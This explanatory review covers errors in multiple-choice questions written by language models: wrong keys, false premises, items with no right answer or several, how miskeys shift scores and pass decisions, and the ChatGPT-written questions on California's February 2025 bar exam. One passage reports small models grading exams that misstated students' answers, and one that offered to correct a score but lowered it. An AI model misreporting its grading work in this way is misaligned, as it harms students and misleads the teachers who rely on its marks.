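A false sentence in a reading passage may do no harm if no question depends on it, but almost every part of a test item affects who gets the mark. Researchers have published many of the faulty items that language models wrote for them, and these show how each part can fail.

### How each part of an item can fail

The stem of a question can contain a false premise. In the data science courses at Drexel, An and colleagues had a model write questions about Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning. In one question, students had to choose "the correct order of steps", although the order given in the lecture was only a suggestion. One option was to arrange the data before choosing a model, another was to choose the model first, and both work. The item therefore has two right answers, but only one earns the mark.

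A generated answer key can be wrong. In *Not Ready for Prime Time*, Lipow and Rowe (2025) tested four small models at the US Naval Postgraduate School on questions for an introductory course in artificial intelligence. One item describes a technique that uses probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and asks which of four methods is NOT an example. IBM's Granite model gave conditional random fields as the key, but these are an example. The right answer is support vector machines. Granite labelled that option incorrect because it is not a probabilistic graphical model, although that is why it is the right answer. All four models had trouble with negative questions.

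Some keys are out of date. Another item in the same study asks which of four uses of AI is not common, and its key is "creating art", years after image generators became popular. The other three options are also common uses, so the item has no right answer. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* warns of similar errors in medical questions, such as outdated treatments and regional practices presented as universal. A reviewer who was taught an outdated treatment may well approve a key based on it.

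Many generated questions have two defensible answers. One from Drexel asks for the cost function used to train logistic regression, a standard classification method, and its options include both the log likelihood function and the cross-entropy function. Either is defensible because maximising the first is equivalent to minimising the second. Lipow and Rowe found that ambiguity was the most common fault in their multiple-choice questions, even though they had asked for exactly one correct option in their prompts.

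In the worst case, every option in a generated multiple-choice question is correct. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write items in Polish for TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools. One item's question was which process is essential for plant survival: photosynthesis, cellular respiration, transpiration or pollination. Teachers who reviewed the items objected that all four were correct. Pollination is debatable, since a single plant can live without it, but the item is still flawed because the other three answers are correct.

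Other items have no correct option. In one of the TIMSS items, Mrs Kowalska pays 12 zlotys for 3 kilograms of apples and 8 zlotys for 2 kilograms of pears, and pupils must find the total price of one kilogram of each. Both fruits cost 4 zlotys a kilogram, so the answer is 8, but the options are 4, 5, 6 and 10. Säuberli and Clematide looked at reading items that most of their readers got wrong even with the text in front of them. The most common cause was a wrong label, especially where the model had marked an option as true when none was.

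A distractor can also be correct. An item on the sum of 123 and 456 offers 579 as both option A and option C. If the key is A, a child who adds correctly and picks C loses the mark. Duplicates do less harm when both are wrong. The answer to one Drexel item is the mean of each row, and two of its wrong options describe the mean of each column in different words. This penalises nobody, but it lets students rule out both options at once.

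An explanation can teach an error even when the answer key is right. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a model wrote on students' answers in statistics exams, which serves the same purpose as an explanation. It reports errors in 167 pieces of feedback, 137 of them on wrong answers. Some of the feedback rejected correct answers, and some explained statistical concepts wrongly. The errors were unevenly spread, with none in 13 of the 38 tasks. Students who got a question wrong are least able to notice a bad explanation, because they have no correct solution of their own to compare it with.

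### How many generated items are faulty

Most published figures count all questions that a reviewer would not use, whatever the reason. Lipow and Rowe judged about 8% of their 300 multiple-choice questions unusable. Of their 150 true/false questions, 24% were unusable, many because the wording was too confusing. They found no unusable questions among those that asked students to fill in a blank or write a sentence. They also report "hallucinations" in about 5% of generations, but they use the word for nonsensical or irrelevant questions, so it would not cover the wrong key in the Granite item.

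The highest figure comes from Drexel, where about two thirds of the generated questions did not meet the objectives of An and colleagues. This is an estimate from experience. They list twelve types of fault without saying how often each occurred. Six of them can make an item false or impossible to score fairly:

- mistakes in the question or options
- invented concepts
- duplicated options
- ambiguous answers
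- ambiguous questions
- incorrect assumptions

The other six types leave the key correct but make the item too easy or clumsy, for example because the correct option is much longer than the rest. One item contains nothing false but is trivial, because it asks which property returns the shape of an array and the answer is "shape". The two-thirds figure therefore reflects how selective the instructors were, and the share of questions with factual faults could be far smaller.

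Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, did separate the reasons. GPT-4 wrote 260 questions for doctors training in pathology, and 19 specialists and trainees reviewed them, usually one reviewer per question. They kept 108 questions unchanged, edited 86 and discarded 66. The reasons for discarding were:

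| Reason | Questions |
|---|---|
| Too easy, too difficult or too obscure | 28 |
| Wrong focus or repetition | 21 |
| Technical accuracy | 14 |
| Other | 3 |

Of the 260 questions, 14 (5%) were discarded for technical accuracy, and 7 of those had no correct option. The 5% figure understates how many questions were generated with errors, because reviewers also corrected some wrong keys and kept the questions. One reviewer wrote that the answer had been "totally incorrect as initially written", and another edited a question to make a different option the best one.

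A smaller study in anatomy suggests a higher rate of factual faults. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions*, subject experts reviewed 100 questions written by a chatbot, 20 on each of five topics. They judged 17 unusable, mainly because of factual inaccuracies. All 20 questions on the male genitourinary system were potentially usable, but 7 of the 20 on the female genitourinary system were not. An estimate based on only one of these two topics would have put the rate of unusable questions at 0% or 35%.

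### Generated and real items side by side

Muszyński and colleagues asked five experienced teachers to rate 80 generated mathematics items and, for comparison, 20 real TIMSS items. Another five teachers did the same for science. The prompts used to generate items included zero, one, three or five real items as examples. The researchers replaced nine obviously unusable items, mostly duplicates, but otherwise did little editing. The table gives the percentage of favourable ratings, with the range across the four prompts for generated items.

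| Criterion | Real maths | Generated maths | Real science | Generated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content is correct | 94 | 85–95 | 92 | 82–90 |
| Exactly one correct answer | 93 | 88–92 | 80 | 83–91 |

On the second criterion, the real science items scored lower than the generated items from every prompt. TIMSS items go through long review and trials before use, so it is unlikely that a fifth of them are faulty. The teachers had no joint training, and on this criterion two teachers gave the same verdict on a science item only about 80% of the time. With at most 20 real items, a few disputed ones could also account for the low figure. For the same reasons, a rating of 85% for generated items does not mean 15% of them are faulty.

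None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though with 20 items from each prompt the study could have missed fairly large ones. The teachers did, however, find the real items more attractive and usually better matched to the children's level.

The study also does not show how often GPT-4o gets the answer key wrong. The prompt asked for an item without a key, so the teachers judged only whether one correct option existed. GPT-4o wrote the keys separately for a later trial in schools. The researchers corrected them while marking but did not report how many were wrong.

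### Language models as judges

Expert reviewers are expensive, so some researchers use language models to rate the questions. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* describes a pilot study of this kind. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote just over 1,000 mathematics questions from textbook extracts, using the same pipeline. Both models then rated these questions and about 1,000 real ones from the SAT (a US college admissions test) on 24 criteria, with the source of each question hidden.

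For correctness of the key, every set got an average between 4.94 and 4.98 out of 5 from both judges. Such averages can hide a noticeable number of errors. If 1.5% of the questions had a wrong key and scored 1, and all the others scored 5, the average would be

0.985 × 5 + 0.015 × 1 = 4.94

That would be about 16 miskeyed questions in a set of 1,071. The same average could come from a few dozen scores of 4 and no wrong keys. The judges may also have missed errors they would have made themselves, and nobody reports a full human check of the keys.

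The ratings for absence of hallucinations can be misleading. Gemini gave the real SAT questions 4.18 and the generated ones about 4.9, which implies that the real questions contained more hallucinations. This is probably because some SAT questions lost their graphs and tables when a program extracted the text, and Gemini treated references to a missing graph as unsupported claims. GPT-5-nano gave the same SAT questions an average of 5.00.

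Smaller models have made much cruder errors as judges. Lipow and Rowe had Cogito, one of their four models, write exams and mark the correct answers. All four models then graded the exams, with Cogito's own answers presented as a student's, so every exam should have received full marks. In about 70% of the multiple-choice tests, the grader misreported which answer the student had chosen. In about 15%, it attributed an answer to the student that was not among the options. Across all types of exam, the total score did not match the grader's own marks in 75% of cases. When a researcher pointed out that an answer marked wrong matched the key, Cogito's reply included an offer to correct the score but lowered it from 25 to 24.

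These errors had little to do with knowledge of the subject. In more than 95% of the cases where a grader swapped the student's answer for another, the answer it called correct was the one in the key. The models had the most trouble with true/false exams, because they took the answer "false" to mean that the answer was wrong. They graded written answers fairly well. All four models took up less than 8 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary graphics card, so the results do not apply to leading models. But a teacher who runs a free model on a laptop may still get a grader of this quality.

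### A score with four error types

A general hallucination benchmark has no place for a missing correct option or a key that contradicts its explanation. Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, propose a score designed for multiple-choice items:

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + w₃H₃ + w₄H₄

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1, and each of the other terms is either 0 or 1:

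- H₁ is 1 if the explanation does not support the key.
- H₂ is 1 if the number of valid options is anything other than one.
- H₃ is 1 if the explanation makes a factual claim that is missing from a reference collection of facts.
- H₄ is 1 if a step in the reasoning or calculation reaches a wrong conclusion.

The score covers several of the faults described above. The item about Mrs Kowalska's fruit gets H₂ = 1 because no option is valid, and the item about plant survival gets the same score because several options are valid. An item about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize whose key is 1912 but whose explanation gives 1911 gets H₁ = 1.

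However, the factual check applies only to the explanation. Suppose a stem reads "Marie Curie, who won her second Nobel Prize in 1912, was born in which city?" Warsaw is the only valid option, and the explanation, that she was born there in 1867, is true. All four terms are 0, so the item gets a perfect score even though the year in the stem is wrong.

No term directly measures whether the key is the valid option. The other terms establish this indirectly if every claim in the explanation is true and the key follows from them, but this fails for items that ask for the best answer. In NBME's example of a man with spreading weakness and lost reflexes, suppose the key were poliomyelitis instead of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The explanation could truthfully say that poliomyelitis causes weakness and loss of reflexes, and a lenient judge would accept this as support for the key. A judge who required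 the diagnosis to follow with certainty would reject this key, but would also have to reject the correct one.

The third term also penalises true statements that are missing from the reference collection. Because H is a weighted sum, a serious fault can count no more than a slight one. With equal weights, an item with two right answers scores 0.25, the same as an item whose only fault is a wrong date in the explanation, although only the first fault can lose a student a mark.

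Wang and Katsaggelos used the score to guide repeated revision by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They say that hallucinations fell by about half after one round and by over 90% after seven, but they do not report the weights, the number of questions or any human review. The result may therefore show only that the revised items passed the program's own checks, which is a weaker claim than the title's "hallucination-free".

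### When distractors hallucinate

*Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, a study presented at the April 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, used RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. Answer keys written by language models contained less hallucination than those written by people, but the models' distractors contained more. Only an abstract is available, and it does not name the models, give figures or define hallucination.

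Distractors are supposed to be false, so the second result is not necessarily bad. If a passage says that a queen bee can lay 2,000 eggs a day, a program that compares each option with the passage would count the distractor "200" as a hallucination, although it is a good distractor. The program would also count "as many as a whale", which no child would choose. The passage may support a distractor that contains no hallucination, which would give the item a second right answer. A higher rate among distractors could therefore mean that they are more clearly wrong, more absurd or both.

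The abstract also reports a wider gap in factual accuracy between keys and distractors in the generated items. This makes the key easier to defend against complaints, but may also help students who have barely understood the passage pick out the key.

The result for keys is just as hard to interpret without a definition. People who write reading items often want students to draw a conclusion, so the key might be "The queen has a tiring life", which the passage never states. A program could mark that key as unsupported but accept a model's key that copies a phrase from the passage. If so, the generated keys would be closer to the text without being right more often. Readers would have to solve both sets of items and examine the disputed keys to find out which set has more wrong keys.

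### Wrong keys in exams written by people

Some answer keys in human-written exams are wrong. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 language models a set of statistics exams and used the answers to check the multiple-choice keys. When at most one model agreed with a key, they checked the exam materials. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high school exam from Arkansas. One question asked about three sampling methods, and its key had the first two in the wrong order. They found no errors in the 40 questions of an established test for introductory college courses or in 8 questions from a graduate exam.

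Two errors in 25 questions is 8%, and two in all 73 is 2.7%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the error rate for exams in general. Even if the 25 questions were a random sample of high school questions, two errors would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 26%. There may also be more errors, because the method misses a wrong key if two or more models choose the same wrong answer.

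An and colleagues give another example in the introduction to their paper. To illustrate a useful practice question, they ask which line of Python code calculates the mean of each column in a table, and they offer data.mean() and data.mean(axis=0) as separate options. The two do the same thing, because axis=0 is the default.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The figures for generated questions (8% from the Naval Postgraduate School, 17% from anatomy, 25% from pathology and 67% from Drexel) cannot be meaningfully averaged because they count different kinds of problems. The anatomy figure consists mostly of factual errors, the pathology figure mostly of questions at the wrong level or on the wrong subject, and the Drexel figure includes questions that were only dull. The TIMSS percentages count teachers' ratings instead of questions, so they cannot be included in an average with the others.

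Results depend as much on the judge as on the definition. *ORQA* (2026), a project that generates questions about professional knowledge, found that human and automated verdicts on which questions were good matched about 67% of the time. If people approved 70 out of 100 questions, a program with 67% agreement could approve as few as 37 of the 100 or as many as 97.

Models also change faster than studies appear. An and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tran and colleagues on questions for computing courses. GPT-4 correctly answered 78.5% of the questions it wrote, but GPT-3 answered at most 37% correctly, so an average of the two would misrepresent both. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the pathology and TIMSS questions, and current models probably have lower error rates.

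A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems, because the same judges apply the same criteria to generated and human-written items. It needs many items, since wrong keys are fairly rare. If 2% of human keys and 4% of generated keys were wrong, researchers would need about 1,100 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The TIMSS panel had 20 real items per subject. The SAT pilot had enough questions, but its only judges were the two models that had written the generated questions.

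## How faulty questions change scores and pass decisions

Test developers can check a question using the answers people gave to it. They usually calculate its difficulty and discrimination, and a wrong answer key often affects both.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Difficulty is the share of test takers who answer an item correctly:

difficulty = correct answers / test takers

The name is confusing, because a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination is how strongly success on the item goes with a high score on the whole test. Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, gives the usual method. The developer ranks test takers by total score, takes the top 27% and the bottom 27%, and calculates

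discrimination index = share correct in the top group − share correct in the bottom group

The 27% cutoff is a convention. *ChatGPT's quality*, a study of generated physics questions, uses the top and bottom quarters instead. The index can reach 1 only for items of medium difficulty. For example, if 10% of test takers answer an item correctly, and all of them are in the top group, the index is 0.10/0.27, or 0.37. A negative index means that the weakest group did better on the item than the strongest. Developers normally remove such items because they tend to rank test takers in the opposite order from the rest of the test.

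### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that the right answer to an item is B but the key is C. The percentages below are invented.

| Option | Top 27% who choose it | Middle 46% | Bottom 27% | Difficulty if this is the key | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (wrong key) | 5% | 12% | 20% | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| B (right answer) | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | +0.40 |

When the item is scored with the wrong answer key, it looks very hard and its discrimination index is negative. Rescoring the same answers with the corrected key shows that the item is good.

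The wrong key lowers strong students' scores more than weak students' scores. A student in the top group has an 80% chance of choosing the right answer and a 5% chance of choosing the answer the key wrongly marks as correct, so the error lowers that student's score by 0.75 of a mark on average. In the bottom group, the average loss is 0.20 of a mark.

Suppose a test has 50 items, a pass mark of 30, and two items whose keys mark a wrong answer as correct. A student who answers 31 items correctly, including those two, scores 29 and fails. Another student who answers 29 items correctly, but chooses the wrong answer marked as correct on both faulty items, scores 31 and passes. Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, warn of errors in both directions, especially where a score decides who gets a professional licence.

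Wrong answer keys changed pass decisions in Minnesota in 2000, on a mathematics test that students had to pass to graduate from high school. The scoring company, National Computer Systems, told CBS News that the order of some questions had changed and that it had corrected the key for one version of the test but not the other. MPR's *NCS Pearson settles testing lawsuit for $7 million* (2002) reports that the company scored six questions wrongly. More than 47,000 students got incorrect scores. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reports that 7,930 of them, about one in six, received a fail when they had passed, including 54 seniors who did not get their diplomas. This was a clerical error, but a key that a language model got wrong would affect scores in the same way.

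### Errors that most test takers share

Statistics work well when strong test takers know the right answer. Stahl and Applegate, who worked at the testing company Pearson VUE, simulated ten adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question to suit the test taker. Each test had 1,200 simulated test takers and eight items with wrong keys. They flagged an item if it met three conditions:

- at most 20% of answers were correct;
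- the item had become much harder than its earlier record suggested;
- even very able test takers had an estimated chance of 40% or less of getting it right.

These rules flagged 68 of the 80 miskeyed cases and none of the 14,640 sound ones. Seven of the 12 misses involved the same item, the hardest of the eight. A wrong key on a hard item is difficult to detect because few people know the right answer.

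The simulated test takers answered according to their ability, so the simulation did not include mistakes that strong students share with whoever wrote the key. Such a mistake occurred in October 1980 on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. An item showed a pyramid with a square base and another with a triangular base, and asked how many faces would be exposed if they were joined at matching triangular faces. The pyramids have five and four faces, and the join hides two, so the key was 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* describes how Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old from Florida, reached a different answer. In two places, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other, so each pair forms a single face and only five remain.

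In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined almost 830,000 test takers' answers to this item and found that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake. More data would not have helped, because the problem was what people believed about the pyramids.

A 1982 SAT item had no correct option. Circle A rolls around the outside of circle B, whose radius is three times as large, and the item asked how many revolutions A makes before its centre returns to the start. The intended answer was 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. But if A has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius r + 3r = 4r. That path is four times A's circumference, so A turns four times, which was not an option. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), three students discovered the error separately. Wainer, Wadkins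 and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, studied the answers of more than 100,000 test takers. They considered the question ambiguous because it did not specify the frame of reference for counting turns, but found that almost nobody had noticed this.

Good item statistics therefore show only that people who do well on the rest of the test tend to choose the key, which can still be false. This is a particular weakness with generated items, because a language model learns from human writing and can pick up the same misconceptions as the students. If the key is that the Amazon rainforest produces much of Earth's oxygen, a claim made in the generated PIRLS passage, the students who have read most about rainforests may be the most likely to choose it.

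### When knowing more costs marks

A false premise in the stem can penalise a small group of well-informed students without producing suspicious item statistics. Suppose a stem says that the Amazon produces much of Earth's oxygen and asks what would happen to the air if the forest disappeared. The keyed answer is that oxygen would soon run low, and one distractor is that the amount would hardly change. Students who know that the forest uses up nearly all the oxygen it makes will choose the distractor, which is correct, and lose the mark.

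Suppose that a fifth of the top group know this and that only 10% of them choose the key, compared with 90% of the others in the group. The share of the top group who get the mark is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%

If nobody in the bottom group knows about the oxygen and 40% of them choose the keyed answer, the discrimination index is +0.34, so the item looks sound even though most of the best-informed students lost a mark for a correct answer.

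As with the passage about bees, a developer could detect this by comparing students who know the topic with others with similar scores on the rest of the test. Test developers call it differential item functioning when groups of equal ability perform differently on an item. They often check for it between boys and girls, but that comparison will not reveal a false premise unless one sex knows more about the subject.

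A mathematics question can also have a false premise. In Muszyński and colleagues' TIMSS study, one item written by GPT-4o asks pupils for the biggest number they can add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4. No such number exists, because any multiple of 4 works, however large. When the researchers gave the question back to the model, it answered 4. If 4 were the key, a pupil who wrote 400 would get no mark for a better answer, and one who saw that the question had no answer might leave it blank.

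Even after a correction, a valid answer can still be marked wrong. Lawrence Denenberg, a graduate student at Harvard, found a third answer to the PSAT item by placing one pyramid inside the other, which gives eight faces, one of the listed options. A spokesman for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, agreed that the answer was correct, but ETS refused to change the scores again. The spokesman said the test was not meant for mathematics professors or graduate students.

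### Trials of generated items

In an October 2025 report for the IEA, which runs TIMSS, Muszyński and colleagues describe a trial in 36 Polish schools. They collected 1,397 test records from fourth-graders and excluded 196 for reasons such as unfinished tests, rushing, late starts or leaving the test window, which left 1,201 pupils. Each pupil took a selection from 96 generated and 96 real TIMSS items, so about 300 pupils answered each item.

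The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a pupil's ability. A negative slope means the same as a negative discrimination index. The researchers left out one TIMSS item because of a technical error. The table shows how many of the remaining items had each problem.

| Problem | Generated items (96) | TIMSS items (95) |
|---|---|---|
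| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination | 11 | 6 |
| Too easy | 14 | 4 |
| Too difficult | 18 | 1 |
| Poor fit to the model | 11 | 5 |
| Different results for boys and girls of equal ability | 2 | 2 |
| A distractor that fewer than 5% chose | 16 | 23 |
| At least one problem | 55 | 37 |

The generated and TIMSS items differed most in difficulty, with 32 generated items outside the intended range compared with five TIMSS items. The TIMSS items did worse on distractors. The two kinds of item measured much the same abilities, with estimated correlations of 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science.

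The trial does not show how often GPT-4o writes false items, because the researchers rejected items with incorrect statements, no right option or duplicate options before testing, and corrected the generated keys while scoring. The four items with negative discrimination passed these checks. Three of them came from the 32 items that teachers had rated favourably in the earlier review, so expert approval did not guarantee that an item would discriminate well. The report does not explain what was wrong with the four. If generated and real items were equally likely to have negative discrimination, all four would fall among the generated ones about 6% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

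One generated science item had to be left out of the model because no pupil got it right. This can happen when an item is far too hard or when its key is wrong, and only someone who solves the item can tell which.

Evidence on generated reading tests is thinner. *Psychometrics and Linguistics in ChatGPT-Generated Reading Tests Compared with CET-4* (April 2026) recruited 121 participants to compare such tests with CET-4, a national English test for university students in China. A sample of that size gives imprecise figures for single items. Even if all 121 answered an item, the top and bottom groups would have about 33 people each. If 80% of the top group and 40% of the bottom group answered correctly, the index of +0.40 would have a margin of error of about 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the 300 pupils per item in Poland. Comparing averages across many items would be more precise.

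In *Generating multiple-choice items for a B2 English reading test with GPT-4*, the items had acceptable discrimination and fit statistics, but expert reviewers said most of them needed substantial revision, often because the distractors were implausible or the items did not match the reading skill they were meant to test.

In health education, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* combined two studies that compared questions from ChatGPT 3.5 with human-written ones. The average discrimination index differed by 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.20. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough that a large difference could exist. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

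### Flawed questions and pass rates in medical exams

None of these trials involved pass decisions. The best evidence on those comes from human-written exams at a medical school. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, studied four basic science exams with 219 multiple-choice items. Three judges who had not seen the results classified 100 of the items as flawed and the rest as standard.

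The flaws were in the format. Most flawed items had stems that posed no clear question or asked what was NOT true, and others used options such as "all of the above". The study is therefore evidence that badly written items can affect who passes, but it did not measure the effect of factually false items.

Faculty experts had set a passing value for every item before the exams, so Downing could calculate separate pass marks for the standard items and the flawed items. Some of the 749 exam results came from the same students on different exams.

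| | Passed the flawed items | Failed the flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the standard items | 544 | 102 |
| Failed the standard items | 30 | 73 |

If the disagreements were only random, the two counts, 102 and 30, should have been closer together. Most of the gap came from one exam, in which 85% of students passed the standard items but only 50% passed the flawed ones. On another exam, the pass rates were almost equal, at 72% and 73%.

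Downing suggests that perhaps 10–15% of students failed when they should have passed, solely because of flawed items. His figures do not support so high an estimate for the full exams. On all items together, 112 of the 749 results (15%) were fails. The pass marks were built up item by item, so students who failed both the standard and the flawed items should also have failed the whole exam. They account for 73 of the 112 fails, which leaves at most about 39 students, or 5%, who failed the exam but passed the standard items. Some of those cases would be due to chance, since a shorter set of items gives a less reliable score. Downing urges caution because the two sets differed in length, reliability and sometimes pass mark. They also contained different questions, so the flawed ones may have covered harder material.

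Measurement Research Associates found a similar pattern in a simulation based on real exam data. The pass mark was arbitrarily set at 65%, and 71% of candidates passed on the unflawed items, 52% on all items and 37% on the flawed ones.

In Downing's study, the usual statistics showed little sign of a problem. Average discrimination was similar for the flawed and unflawed questions, and the flawed set was more reliable in three of the four exams after adjustment for length. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, so it does not fall when a fault consistently lowers the same students' scores.

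### Remedies after a test

If someone finds a faulty item after a test, the organisers can correct the key, delete the item or give everyone the mark. Each remedy helps different students. Suppose two items on a 50-item test have wrong keys and the pass mark is 30, or 60%. Three students each answered 29 of the other 48 items correctly. On the two faulty items, Ana chose the right answers, Ben chose the wrongly keyed answers, and Cleo chose other wrong answers.

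| Student | As first scored | Keys corrected | Items deleted, pass mark 60% | Everyone credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29, fail | 31, pass | 29 of 48, pass | 31, pass |
| Ben | 31, pass | 29, fail | 29 of 48, pass | 31, pass |
| Cleo | 29, fail | 29, fail | 29 of 48, pass | 31, pass |

Correcting the key is the most accurate remedy because it gives credit only for knowledge. However, it hurts students like Ben, who may already have heard that they passed. It also works only if the options include a right answer, so it could not have fixed the SAT question about the circles. If an item has two right answers, the organisers can accept both, as ETS did for the PSAT question about the pyramids. That correction raised about 250,000 scores by one to ten points and cost ETS $110,000 in postage and other expenses.

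Deleting the faulty items removes everyone's answers to them from the score. The result then depends on the pass mark. If it stayed at 30, Ana, Ben and Cleo would all fail. If it fell in proportion, 29 out of 48 would be enough, but a student who answered both faulty items and 28 others correctly would still fail. That student would have passed with 30 out of 50 before the deletion, but would have only 28 out of 48, or 58%, after it.

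Test makers often delete faulty questions. In three of the four exams Downing studied, the instructors had dropped a total of 11 questions before the final scoring, mostly because of problems with their content. The State Bar of California left some questions out of scoring in February 2025. After the 1982 SAT error, the College Board deleted the question and rescored 300,000 tests. Most scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by up to 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800.

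Crediting everyone ensures that nobody's score falls. It also lowers the standard, since students in the example now need only 28 right answers on the 48 sound items, or 58%. Where candidates compete for limited places, the extra mark removes the advantage of those who answered correctly.

Silver Chips Online's *PSAT scores raised to fix error* reports that the College Board removed a flawed writing question from the PSAT and changed only the scores that improved, which raised the results of almost 500,000 students. Because the PSAT is also used to select students for National Merit scholarships, students whose scores stayed the same could still lose ground to others.

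None of these remedies makes up for the time a student spent looking for a right answer that did not exist, and a new score may arrive after people have acted on the old one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Henriques and Steinberg (2001) describe Jake Plumley, a high school senior in St. Paul who had passed the Minnesota mathematics test but was told he had failed. He gave up a promising job to go to summer school.

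## The AI-written questions on California's February 2025 bar exam

To practise law in California, people must pass the state's bar exam, a two-day test in which 200 multiple-choice questions count for half the score. On the February 2025 exam, 29 of those questions came from ChatGPT. Nobody told the 4,231 test takers or the California Supreme Court, which has the final say over the exam. The case is unusually well documented because the court demanded an explanation and the state's auditor later reviewed the records.

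### How ChatGPT came to write 29 questions

The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, used to license its multiple-choice questions from the nonprofit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The State Bar was short of money and hoped to save some by letting people take the exam at home, but NCBE does not allow remote testing with its questions. The State Bar therefore hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new ones. The California State Auditor (2026), in *The February 2025 Bar Exam*, found that the two signed their contract only on August 9, 2024. That left six months to write and check the questions, a process that can take NCBE up to three years. Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July exam.

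The contract called for roughly equal numbers of questions in seven subjects but did not list the topics within each subject. In contracts, criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), the State Bar planned to use questions from an exam it gives to some first-year law students. In October, it noticed that these questions did not cover some bar exam topics, such as criminal procedure, which includes the rules on searches and confessions.

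Staff assumed that Kaplan had no time to fill the gap. On October 30, they asked ACS Ventures, the contractor that analysed the exam's statistics, to write the missing questions. ACS had already used ChatGPT to write 14 questions for a trial in November, and 11 of those did well enough to be used on the real exam. The other 18 ACS questions on the exam were new.

The State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, describes how ACS wrote prompts for its assigned topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure. ACS did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers, which later reviewers were supposed to do.

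Kaplan's contract required people to conceive and write the questions, and allowed AI only to improve what they had written. ACS's contract was for statistical services and had no rules on AI. Staff relied on a clause that let them ask for other advice, and did not tell the State Bar's executive director or its board. By the time of the audit, nobody still working at the State Bar could say who had made the decision.

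### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS analysed all 200 questions, including its own. It flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, that poorly distinguished stronger candidates from weaker ones, or for which candidates had chosen only one or two of the four options. The table combines the auditor's counts with the petition's and gives 95% intervals calculated from them.

| Source | Questions | Flagged | Share flagged (95% interval) | Negative discrimination | Removed from scoring |
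|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through ACS | 29 | 13 | 45% (28–62%) | 6 | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 | 16% (11–24%) | 9 | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 | 15% (8–27%) | 2 | 6 (11%) |

The 45% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 29 AI questions, but the difference between the sources is too large to attribute to chance. If the source made no difference, the probability of 13 or more of the 40 flags falling on AI questions would be less than one in a thousand.

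The removal rates are closer together because the State Bar removed questions for several reasons. It dropped every question with negative discrimination, meaning that weaker candidates did better on it than stronger ones. All six AI removals were for this reason, which affected 21% of the AI questions, 8% of Kaplan's and 4% of the first-year questions. ACS then dropped eight more to bring the total down to 175, and another four because of doubts about the law. Removal doesn't always mean that a question was faulty, since one of the eight was a first-year question with no apparent problem, which discriminated well and which 66% of candidates got right.

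### Whether ChatGPT explains the difference

The AI questions covered a different mix of subjects from the rest. Of the 29 AI questions, 14 were in criminal law and procedure, including 8 of the 13 that were flagged. The subject itself does not seem to explain the flags, since only one of the 15 criminal questions from other sources was flagged. If the AI questions in each subject had been flagged at the same rate as the other questions in that subject, about 4 would have been flagged, not 13. But ACS was writing for topics that the first-year questions had missed, and those topics may be harder to write good questions about. The published counts are broken down only by subject, so they can't show whether this was the case.

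The questions also went through different processes. Kaplan's lawyers wrote, edited and reviewed their questions in several rounds, revising them when reviewers found problems. No lawyer at ACS edited ChatGPT's drafts, most of which ACS produced in November, before the State Bar finalised the exam on January 10. The figures therefore compare a hurried process that used ChatGPT with a somewhat less hurried one that used lawyers. They do not measure how ChatGPT would have done with the same editing, or how a lawyer would have done with ACS's deadline.

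The AI questions had the highest share of flags, although the November trial should have given them an advantage. The trial had already removed weak questions, and 11 of the 29 AI questions had passed it, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 117 and none from the first-year exam.

### Whether the questions were false

The flags are statistical, and ACS could assign them without reading the questions. Neither the auditor nor the State Bar reported finding a hallucination in the AI-written questions.

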